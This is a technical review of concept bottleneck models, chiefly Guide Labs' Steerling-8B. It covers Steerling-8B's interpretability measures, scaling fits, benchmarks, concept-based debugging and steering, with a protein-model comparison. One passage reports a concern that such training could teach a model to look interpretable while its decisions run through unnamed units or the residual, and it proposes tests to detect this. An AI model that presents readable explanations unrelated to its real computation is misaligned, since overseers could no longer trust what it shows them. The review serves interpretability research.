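For "lure", this is (3.1 + 1.2) / 4.7, or 0.91. But the 1.2 comes from concepts that had no names in training, so the named concepts supply only 3.1 / 4.7, or 0.66.

The measure also ignores whether the parts have the same sign. Suppose the known part is 3.1, the unknown part is −2.9 and the residual is 0.4. The concept contribution is then 6.0 / 6.4, or 0.94, even though the known and unknown parts nearly cancel and the residual supplies two thirds of the final logit of 0.6.

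Steerling-8B's average of 0.876 combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output the 33,732 known concepts account for. The unknown concepts can be named later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that respond to British spelling, typing errors or broken Unicode characters. But names given after training are post-hoc explanations, and the training did not constrain the units to match them.

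A better set of unknown concepts can raise concept contribution even if the named ones stay the same. Guide Labs saves memory by storing the unknown concepts' vectors as the product of two smaller tables, which takes about 27 million numbers instead of 414 million. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the same list of named concepts, concept contribution was about 0.90 with the full table and 0.80 with the compressed one.

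### What it costs to remove the residual

Without the residual, the final layer gets only k̂ + û, and concept contribution is 1.0 by definition. Guide Labs tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's error in predicting text was higher than with a residual from the start, and it stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the model with a residual. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so removing the residual cut the margin over chance by nearly half.

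Guide Labs kept the residual for that reason. In the notes to its software package, it calls the residual a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity". That description fits the residual's average share of the logits, about 12 per cent, but the test suggests that the model depends on the residual more than this share implies.

The version without a residual still had about 100,000 unlabelled units, so it was not a strict bottleneck either. A model restricted to the named concepts would presumably lose much more performance. The small loss that Guide Labs reports is for a model in which information can bypass the named concepts through both the unlabelled units and the residual.

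### A training run with setbacks

The main training run used 1.24 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and questions and answers that software generated from them, and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. The run went smoothly by the usual signs, but accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, peaked around the middle and then fell by about a quarter. The independence loss also rose sharply in the last third.

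Guide Labs traced the fall in MMLU accuracy to its masking schedule, which raised the average share of masked tokens from 20 to 80 per cent over the run. In a follow-up that supports this, training the finished model on 10 billion more tokens with a uniform mix of masking rates raised MMLU accuracy from 29.8 to 41.6 per cent, while the same amount of training with heavy masking lowered it to 28.0 per cent. For the independence loss, Guide Labs blames the heavy masking together with the reduced use of true labels, but its only evidence is the timing.

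The training data also contained only about 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code. A second stage of 150 billion tokens added more of both and used uniform masking. MMLU accuracy rose to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent.

These setbacks bear on the scaling claim because tests on a smaller model had revealed neither problem. When Guide Labs compared the masking schedules on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the one that later caused damage in the large model performed slightly better. The rise in the independence loss had not appeared at that size either.

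### Benchmark results

The table compares the model after the second stage with open models of similar size. The average covers seven benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
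| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of these models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The six average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is about 11 per cent below that. But two of the six are much weaker than the others and pull the average down. Steerling-8B beats those two and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points.

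LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a masked diffusion model. The two are level on HellaSwag, but LLaDA leads by almost 20 points on MMLU and 26 on GSM8K.

The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, this version averaged 33.6, against 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for Llama 3. It beat only Llama 2, which averaged 27.9.

These comparisons don't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and amount of computation, and Steerling-8B's masking schedule hurt its results. It is fair to conclude that a model with a concept layer can reach the performance of ordinary open models from 2023.

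### The scaling study

To measure directly how much a concept layer worsens performance, Guide Labs trained smaller left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each of these four families, it set four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes per budget, giving the smaller models more text. A curve fitted to the results shows which size does best at each budget and how low its error gets.

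Guide Labs then fitted power laws to these best results. If the best size grows as C^a, where C is the computation, an exponent of 0.528 means that ten times the computation calls for a model about 3.4 times as large. If the error falls as C^b, an exponent of −0.060 means that ten times the computation lowers it by about 13 per cent. A separate fit to all the models estimates the error that would remain with unlimited size and data:

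L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

Here P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L∞ the remaining error. The table gives the results with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Family | Exponent for best size | Exponent for error | Remaining error L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
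| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Ten times the computation lowers the error of the diffusion models by 15 per cent with concepts and 11 per cent without, so the gap between them changes as computation increases. Taken literally, the fits imply that models with a concept layer will eventually predict text better than models without one. Guide Labs reads the difference as a small, fixed shift in the exponents, and concludes that the error added by the concept layer does not grow with scale. That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a fixed shift in an exponent makes the gap change with scale.

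That is hard to believe, and Guide Labs points to a likely cause. All the models used the same list of concepts, so the concept layer made up 89 per cent of the smallest model, which had a backbone of about 10 million parameters, but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. The oversized layer holds back the smallest models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The same distortion could hide a performance penalty that grows slowly among larger models.

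The estimates of the remaining error are too uncertain to settle the matter. The first version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from June 2026, gave an interval of 1.00 to 2.10 for diffusion models with concepts. The August revision widened it to 0.14 to 2.47. The estimate also depends on how one measures the error of a diffusion model. Four methods gave estimates from 1.9 to 3.4 for the same diffusion models without concepts.

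It is unclear whether adding concepts raises or lowers the exponent for the best size of diffusion models. The tables give 0.503, which is lower than the exponent without concepts, but the text of an appendix gives 0.686, which is higher.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude Guide Labs describes, since the largest budget in the study is only about 50 times the smallest. The families without concepts stop at 10²⁰ operations and those with concepts start at 10¹⁹, so their budgets overlap over roughly a factor of ten.

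### Predicting the large model

Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the study. The formula for L(P, D), fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicts an error of 2.61 for a model of its size. The actual error was 2.72, which makes the perplexity about 12 per cent higher than predicted. A straight power law was much less accurate, predicting an error of 2.25.

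This is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but some of the agreement may be luck, because Steerling-8B's training data and masking schedule differed from those of the small models. The result shows that developers can roughly forecast how a large model with a concept layer will perform. The study does not include a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept layer, so it can't show how much the layer reduces performance.

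Guide Labs expects the concept layer to shrink to less than 1 per cent of a very large model, but it also hopes to reach millions of concepts, and the layer grows with each added concept. Each known concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one for its vector. A million known concepts would therefore add about 8 billion parameters to a model with Steerling-8B's hidden state, doubling its size.

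### Do the concepts become clearer?

Guide Labs tracked four measures of interpretability across the small models and used them to predict Steerling-8B's values. The measures are concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and alignment, which is how well a concept's vector matches its name. A language model rates alignment by judging how well the name fits the tokens whose logits the vector raises most. Guide Labs made one set of predictions from the amount of computation alone and another from model size and number of tokens as separate variables.

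| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with more computation among the small models, in both the left-to-right and diffusion families. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and separating known from unknown ones, while more training text mainly improved alignment.

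The alignment result is the most persuasive, because no loss directly trains the small models for alignment. A rating of 3.77 lies between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. The judge was Mistral-Small, which also wrote the concept names. More training did not always improve alignment, which peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling-8B's main run and then fell to 3.73.

The concept loss is much less informative than its match with the prediction suggests. It averages over all 33,732 concepts, and the annotator marks only about eight of them in each chunk. A layer that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0022, close to Steerling-8B's reported 0.002. The layer may detect concepts well, but precision and recall for each concept would be better evidence.

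The independence loss was lower than the forecast from computation alone, and Guide Labs presents it as better than predicted. However, it was about two and a half times the forecast of 0.62 from model size and training tokens, a method that fits the small models better. The loss also depends on the length of the vectors, so halving every known and unknown vector would cut it to a sixteenth without changing any correlation. After training on instructions, the loss rose to 2.86, while concept contribution and alignment improved slightly, to 0.893 and 3.81.

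### Outside checks

All these measurements of Steerling-8B come from its developer. Others can run the model, as an engineer did on a desktop machine for Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, but running it does not test the scaling results. The first public software release left out the training code, which makes it hard for others to repeat the study or train the missing model without a concept layer.

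A writer on the forum LessWrong raised the more basic objection in *Steerling-8B* that training a model to make its readable units match human labels could teach it to look interpretable while its decisions depend on something else. The exact sum rules out the extreme case, in which the named concepts have no effect, because every active concept whose vector bears on a token raises or lowers that token's logit. But the named concepts could still contribute little while the unknown ones or the residual carry the same information in another form, and the independence loss would penalize only the linear part of that overlap.

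One way to find out would be to retrain a small version with shuffled concept labels, as Park did with image models. If concept contribution stayed just as high with meaningless labels, the measure would not be evidence that the named concepts matter. Another test would take less compute and need only the released model: remove the known part of the hidden state, hold the other two parts fixed, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Removing the unknown part in the same way would show whether the model depends more on the known part or the unknown part.

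## Finding and repairing faults through the concept layer

Debugging changes the model itself, whereas correcting a concept by hand changes one prediction, and the model can make the same mistake on the next image. A person debugging the model notices an error, checks which concepts drove the answer, decides which part of the model is at fault, repairs it, and tests the model again.

Suppose a model sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and labels a woodpecker beside a lake as a waterbird. With a linear label predictor, a user can list each concept's contribution to the waterbird score. If "hooked seabird beak" contributes a lot although the beak is straight, the encoder has made a mistake. If "lake" contributes a lot, the encoder was right about the lake, but the label predictor treats the scenery as evidence about the bird. If all the concept values are right and the weights look sensible,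 the model may lack a concept that would separate this woodpecker from a waterbird.

Replacing every predicted value with the true one helps to tell these cases apart.

| Part at fault | Result with true concept values | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The answer becomes right | Correct the concept labels, or add images that show the concept in other settings |
| Label predictor | The answer stays wrong, but a new predictor trained on balanced data gets it right | Remove weights or retrain the predictor |
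| Concept list | The answer stays wrong even with the new predictor | Add concepts |

Leakage or a side channel makes this check less reliable.

The final test needs images in which the suspected shortcut suggests the wrong answer, such as landbirds beside lakes. The shortcut still leads to many right answers on ordinary test images, so removing it can lower accuracy there even when the repair has worked.

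### Birds on changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a test of this kind, TravelingBirds, by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they shuffled the pairings, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, shuffled backgrounds | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds |
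|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

On images with shuffled backgrounds, the bottleneck models were 13 to 15 points more accurate than the unrestricted network. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so a model could use the background to identify the species. The background was less useful for predicting any single concept, because several species with different backgrounds can share a concept such as a white throat.

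Even so, the bottleneck models misidentified almost half the birds. In the independently trained model, the extra errors must come from the encoder, because the label predictor learned only from concept labels and so cannot have learned anything about backgrounds. A concept error of 7.2 per cent means about eight wrong values out of 112 per photograph, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs.

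Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust. If nearly all the white-throated species had appeared over water, the encoder could have learned to use water as a sign of a white throat.

### Pruning a concept

When the label predictor relies on an irrelevant concept, the simplest repair is to set that concept's weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this on post-hoc models in ten scenarios from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. In one, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. The researchers removed the weight connecting "dog" to the class "table".

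They also tried rescaling the remaining positive weights so that the class kept the same total. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 1 for "wood" and 1 for "legs" (invented numbers). Removing "dog" leaves a total of 2, which puts "table" at a disadvantage against classes that still have all their weights. Multiplying the two remaining weights by 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 restores the total of 5.

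The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. The last column is for models that the researchers retrained on images from the test setting.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Retrained on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| With side channel | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Pruning and rescaling gave almost half the gain that retraining did, without any new images. The edit helped less in the model with a side channel, which still receives the whole hidden state, including any information about dogs.

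In these scenarios the researchers knew which concept to remove. For a second experiment, they recruited 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning, without telling them what the shortcut was. Each volunteer edited models for nine scenarios, such as one in which every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

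After volunteers deleted concepts, accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent. Deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4 per cent, so the volunteers' judgement mattered. All 30 volunteers improved their models on average, but only eight did so in every scenario. Models with a side channel improved almost as much, from 64.2 to 73.6 per cent, so a side channel does not always preserve the shortcut when concepts are deleted.

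Every scenario contained a shortcut, however, so the study does not show whether people would leave a sound model alone. It also counted only images of the affected class, so it could not detect whether the edited models began to mistake other objects for keyboards.

### Why the shortcut can survive

Deleting a concept removes one input to the label predictor, but the same information may still affect the prediction in other ways. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, describe two ways removal can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, or the model may have relied on that concept too heavily to work well without it.

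A small linear example shows the first problem. Suppose the value of "beach" always equals 0.6 times "harbor" plus 0.5 times "sand", and the waterbird score gives "beach" a weight of 2. After someone deletes "beach", retraining can restore exactly the same scores by adding 1.2 to the weight for "harbor" and 1.0 to the weight for "sand".

Ordinary retraining encourages such substitutions because the shortcut still predicts the answer in the training data. Enouen and Galhotra observed this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Their original post-hoc model relied on "beach", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After users removed the background concepts and the researchers retrained the model, its five strongest concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

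The users could find this shortcut only because the researchers had included scenery in the concept list. A list of only bird parts would have looked better, but units with names like "orange nape" would have hidden any influence of the background. It can therefore help to include concepts that the model should not use.

### Changing the data before retraining

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the rejected concepts to change the training data. It first uses the model's own encoder to estimate how strongly each rejected concept appears in every training image. This turns a decision about a few concepts into a label for each image, without anyone inspecting the images.

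Next, CBDebug gives more weight to images that go against the shortcut. It makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that the classes no longer have any connection with the rejected concepts. A classifier then estimates the probability η that a given pair of class label and concept values comes from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 90 per cent of each type appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 45 per cent of the real data but only 25 per cent of the shuffled data, so their weight is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5 per cent of the real data and 25 per cent of the shuffled data, so their weight is 5. The weighted groups are then the same size.

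A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the images with low weights. For a post-hoc model, it blends each one with a picture of a rejected concept in a three-to-one ratio. An image of a waterbird on water might get a faint overlay of bamboo but keep its label. CBDebug then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

Six computer science students chose which concepts to remove from post-hoc models and from PIP-Net, a network that learns its own visual concepts as image patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and setting the model handles worst. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors.

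| Method | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal only | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Weighting without altered images | 55.6 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removal alone damaged the post-hoc models but slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because the post-hoc models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and so had fewer concepts left to use after removal.

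CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy in all four combinations. The largest gain was 26 points, for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, but accuracy there was still only about the level of guessing between two classes. Results for this combination also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Altering the images helped in the other three combinations but seems to have hurt in this one.

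The students often disagreed about which concepts to remove. Pairs who edited the same post-hoc model agreed on about half the concepts or fewer, compared with 98 per cent for PIP-Net on Waterbirds and 82 per cent on MetaShift. Choosing from a list of words may be hard because "water", for example, is irrelevant to a bird's anatomy but can be a useful clue to where it lives.

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5, which judged each concept from its name. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair and gender was the shortcut, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent.

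After CBDebug, the five strongest concepts for waterbirds no longer included scenery, and now included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". The researchers call the new concepts more robust, but orange wings are hardly typical of gulls and albatrosses. For post-hoc models, CBDebug also retrains only the label predictor, so if the "orange wings" unit responded to something in the background before, it still does. The higher worst-group accuracy is therefore better evidence of a repair than the new concept names.

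### Editing without full retraining

Some faults come from the training data. An annotator may have marked the wrong concept, or a hospital may need to withdraw a patient's images. Retraining from scratch after each change is slow, so *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate what retraining would produce. The method handles corrected concept labels, deleted concepts and deleted training examples.

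The estimate uses influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model changes when its data change. For corrected labels, the new parameters are approximately

θ_new ≈ θ − H⁻¹ (∇L_new − ∇L_old)

∇L_new and ∇L_old are the gradients of the loss on the affected examples, computed with the corrected and old labels, respectively. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its curvature around the current parameters.

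For example, suppose a model's single parameter, θ, predicts the average of 100 yes/no labels. θ is 0.30, and someone corrects one label from 0 to 1. With a loss of ½(θ − c)² for each label c, the old gradient for that label is 0.30 − 0 = 0.30, the new one is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, and H is 100. The estimate is 0.30 + 1/100 = 0.31, exactly what retraining would give. A neural network's loss is not a simple parabola, so the estimate is only approximate.

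A concept bottleneck needs two such updates. Hu and colleagues update the encoder first and then the label predictor, because changing the encoder also changes the concept values that the label predictor receives. Deleting a concept changes the size of both parts, which the formula cannot handle directly. So they keep the concept's unit in place with its value fixed at zero, apply the updates, and then remove the unit.

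| Deleted concepts | F1 after retraining | F1 after editing | Minutes to retrain | Minutes to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10, knee x-rays | 0.845 | 0.840 | 259 | 2.4 |
| Ten of 112, birds | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87 | 0.6 |

The edited models came close to the retrained ones, and editing took about 1 per cent as long as retraining. (The paper's text gives 22 to 30 per cent, which does not match its own timings.) Hu and colleagues also checked whether deleted examples still affected the model, using a score that tends to be higher for images the model has trained on. The average score for 200 bird images fell from 0.0635 to 0.0521 after deletion, compared with 0.0495 for images the model had never trained on.

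In the main experiments, the researchers chose the labels, concepts and examples to edit at random, so the results show that editing can imitate retraining, but not that it repairs a known fault. If the training data still contain a shortcut, a model edited to match ordinary retraining perfectly would pick up the same substitutes as the Waterbirds model did. The method is more promising when the fault is wrong labels that someone can identify and correct.

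### Three traces for a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* illustrates how to trace Steerling-8B's output with a display for one generated chunk of text. The display shades the prompt's tokens by their influence, ranks the concepts that contributed most, and lists similar passages from the training data.

The shading comes from integrated gradients, which compares each prompt token with a mask token. An ordinary gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing a word. Suppose a logit equals z², where z is 0 for the mask and 2 for the word. Replacing the mask with the word raises the logit by 4. The gradient at z = 2 is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 8, twice the true change. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, which gives 2, and multiplies that by the distance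 to get the correct change of 4.

The choice of starting point matters, and Steerling-8B has a suitable one because it was trained on masked text. Training used masks and real tokens but not blends of the two, so only the two ends of the path are familiar to the model, although Guide Labs describes the whole path as familiar. A user can check an important score by masking the word and running the model again.

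The concept ranking adds up the logit contributions described earlier over all the tokens in the chunk:

Γᵢ = Σₜ kᵢₜ (Kᵢ · W_yₜ)

Here kᵢₜ is the probability of concept i at position t, Kᵢ is the concept's vector, and W_yₜ contains the output weights for the token the model produced at that position. The unknown concepts and the residual have their own totals.

For the third trace, the software averages the model's internal vectors over the chunk and searches an index of the training data for the closest matches. Each match has an identifier that leads to its source document. A different model produced the vectors in the index, so a small network first translates Steerling-8B's vectors into that model's space. The paper requires matches for this kind of trace to reflect what Steerling-8B itself treats as similar, and relying on another model's vectors weakens the claim that they do.

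The matched passages resemble the output but may not have affected it, and the text that did affect it may look quite different. Guide Labs acknowledges this. Influence functions estimate what would happen if a passage were missing from the training data, but Guide Labs does not make this estimate because the calculation is too large for a model of this size.

Suppose someone asks how the lure in a phishing email works, and the model describes how to catch carp. The first trace might give "lure" a high score and "email" almost none. In the second, the concept "fishing" might add 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5 to the logits of three tokens, for a total of 4.0, while "email security" adds only 0.2. The third might list angling guides. Together the traces would suggest that the model used the wrong sense of "lure", and suppressing "fishing" would be an obvious repair to try. They would not explain why the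 backbone gave so little weight to "email".

The paper presents this sequence of diagnosis and correction as one of the model's main benefits, but its main tests cover benchmark accuracy, the interpretability measures and how well the model responds to steering. None of them starts with a set of faulty answers, has someone use the traces to choose a repair, and counts how many answers are right afterwards. Removing a concept's term changes a logit by a known amount, but the answer may not improve, because the unknown concepts and the residual may still push it towards fishing, and each new token affects the ones that follow.

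Guide Labs came closest to a measured repair, in this case of a fault in the model itself. When its researchers tried to steer an early version, about a third of the concepts they tested never became active, however strongly they added the concepts' vectors to the hidden states. The concept values helped to locate the fault by showing that the signal was not reaching the concept layer. The researchers concluded that the model had never encountered such changes in training, so they added examples to the next training stage, and steering improved.

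## Steering output, and how this differs from conditional generation

A user who wants formal text from a language model can ask for it in the input, which is conditional generation, or change the model's internal values as it runs, which is steering. To steer, the user can add a direction that researchers found after training or set a concept unit that the model was trained to use.

### Three ways to ask for an attribute

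In conditional generation, developers attach labels to the training examples, such as the control code "formal" before a passage for a text generator or the class label "robin" for an image generator. Training rewards the model for predicting the output, whether or not it uses the label. If the rest of the input already reveals the attribute, the label adds little, and the model may learn to give it almost no weight. Setting a label that conflicts with the rest of the input may then have little effect.

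A prompt is also an input, but it needs no special labels in training. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to mention programming constructs in every reply, placed before the question "How can I make a cake?"

A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to a finished model's hidden state h, multiplied by a steering factor α:

h ← h + αv

To find the steering vector v, researchers often use pairs of prompts that differ in the attribute. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average hidden state for the informal prompts from the average for the formal ones. If the informal average is (1, 2) and the formal average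 is (3, 1), v is (2, −1). The dot product of v with a hidden state can also detect the attribute. In this example, it is 5 for the formal average and 0 for the informal one. But the model wasn't trained to use v, and later layers may cancel the change v makes or turn it into something else.

A concept unit holds the model's own estimate of the attribute, and the user overwrites that estimate.

| Method | Where the signal enters | Can the model ignore it? | Does the same variable report what the model detects? |
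|---|---|---|---|
| Control code, class label or prompt | The input | Yes, if it learned to rely on other parts of the input | No, it holds what the user asked for |
| Steering vector | A hidden state | Partly, if later layers cancel the change | Sometimes, if the direction is also a good detector |
| Concept unit | The concept layer | Yes, if the unit has small weights or unnamed units carry the same information | Yes |

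### A protein model with 718 concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* directly compares concept units with conditional generation. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a protein language model treats as tokens. The researchers trained CB-pLM, in sizes from 24 million to 3 billion parameters, to fill in masked amino acids. Of its 718 concepts, 14 are physical and chemical properties, such as electric charge, that software can calculate from the sequence. The other 704 come from database records and include the protein's organism, function and location in the cell.

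The encoder predicts all the concepts from one hidden state that summarises the whole protein. Each concept has a learned vector of two numbers, which the model multiplies by the concept's predicted value. A second network produces an unnamed vector for each amino acid. Training separates this vector from the concept vectors with the same kind of loss as in Ismail and colleagues' image generators. A linear layer then predicts each masked amino acid from the concept vectors and the unnamed vector.

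The researchers trained two conditional models on the same data. Both receive the concept values as tags with the input, and one also learns to predict the concepts as a separate output. The table gives perplexity on 10,000 antibodies, where lower is better. LBSTER and ESM2 are protein models without concepts.

| Model | 24 million | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-pLM | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
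| Conditional | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Conditional, also predicts concepts | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| LBSTER | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |

The researchers conclude that the concept layer causes no significant loss. That fits the results at 24 million parameters, but at 150 million CB-pLM's perplexity was 17 to 22 per cent higher than that of the conditional models. The conditional models had the advantage of receiving the true values of the 14 calculated properties, but LBSTER did not receive them and still did better than CB-pLM at that size. At the two largest sizes, the only comparison is with ESM2, a separately developed model, so the lower perplexity there does not isolate the effect of the concept layer.

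### Controlling one property or two

To test control, the researchers tried to raise each of the 14 calculated properties in the 10,000 proteins where it was lowest, and to lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest. They masked 5 per cent of each protein, set the concept to its maximum or minimum, and had the model fill in the masked parts. CB-pLM changed the property in the right direction almost every time, beating the conditional models by more than 15 per cent, and its average change was three times as large as theirs. When the researchers repeated the procedure on CB-pLM's output, the property continued to change, which did not happen with the conditional models.

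The choice of amino acids to mask also matters. To make a protein more aromatic, for example, it helps to replace the amino acids that make it less aromatic. CB-pLM finds them with a gradient that estimates how much masking each amino acid would change the predicted concept. In a test on 50 proteins, this doubled the effect of steering compared with masking at random. The plain conditional model predicts no concepts, so the researchers had to mask its inputs at random, which probably explains part of its poor result. CB-pLM also beat the conditional model that does predict concepts, which is a fairer comparison because both models used the gradient method.

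The near-perfect accuracy probably somewhat overstates the effect of steering. A protein with an extremely low value for some property is likely to move towards the average when a model refills part of it, even without steering. This raises all three models' accuracy, so it doesn't explain CB-pLM's lead.

To test control over two properties at once, the researchers changed a protein's electric charge and hydropathy (how strongly the protein repels water), one after the other. CB-pLM moved both in the right direction 94 per cent of the time, 34 per cent better than the next-best model. Guessing would succeed about 25 per cent of the time.

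They also redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch that may make it less soluble. Each model could make at most five edits. CB-pLM reduced hydropathy more than every other method except LaMBO-2, a model trained specifically to optimise that property. These results are all computational, and they mostly concern properties that follow directly from the sequence. The researchers also tested two species, "rice" and "human", from the 704 database concepts. When they set either one to ten times its usual maximum, a separate classifier assigned most of the new sequences to that species.

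Larger versions of CB-pLM had lower perplexity up to 650 million parameters, but they were no easier to control.

### Reading the weights before steering

Because the last layer is linear, a biologist can check how each concept affects each amino acid before generating anything. In the smallest CB-pLM, these weights match textbook chemistry. The electric charge concept has negative weights for the two acidic amino acids and positive weights for the basic amino acids arginine and lysine, while the aromaticity concept has high weights for the three aromatic amino acids.

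Users can also tell from the weights that a concept will not work. The researchers trained a faulty model with badly scaled aromaticity values, which made the concept very hard to learn. Its weights from aromaticity to the amino acids were all close to zero, and changing the concept did not change the protein's aromaticity. With a conditional model, a user would have to generate proteins to discover this.

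Large weights are less conclusive because they reflect associations in the training data. Tryptophan is the heaviest amino acid, yet its weight for the "molecular weight" concept is negative, so asking for a heavier protein makes tryptophan less likely. The researchers attribute this to biases in the data.

### Amplifying a concept in Steerling-8B

To amplify concept c in Steerling-8B, the software first scales the concept's vector, K_c, to length 1:

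e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖

The method then adds γe_c to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. Tokens the model has already filled in receive no signal, so the steering fades as a block of text nears completion. Nguyen (2026) argues in the Guide Labs post *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that this preserves text quality.

The same strength γ affects some concepts more than others, because their directions align differently with the output weights W_y. Guide Labs therefore sets γ so that the largest increase in any token's logit equals a fixed target τ:

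γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

If τ is 4, a concept whose direction raises the logit of its most affected token by 0.5 gets a strength of 8. If the direction raises that logit by 2, the strength is 2. The formula covers only the direct effect of adding the direction once, just before the output. The software adds it at several layers, and later layers transform it, so the actual change in the logits can differ considerably from τ.

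Mechanically, this is a steering vector, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters rather than estimated afterwards. The signal enters before the concept layer, so the concept's unit still has to respond to it. In the early version, the units for about a third of the tested concepts never responded.

Guide Labs added two losses to fix this, using about 400 million tokens labelled word by word. The first, applied while the software injects a concept, is −log k, where k is the concept's probability at that position. This loss falls from 2.30 at k = 0.1 to 0.11 at k = 0.9. The second is −log of the total probability of the words most typical of the concept, so that an active unit also affects the wording.

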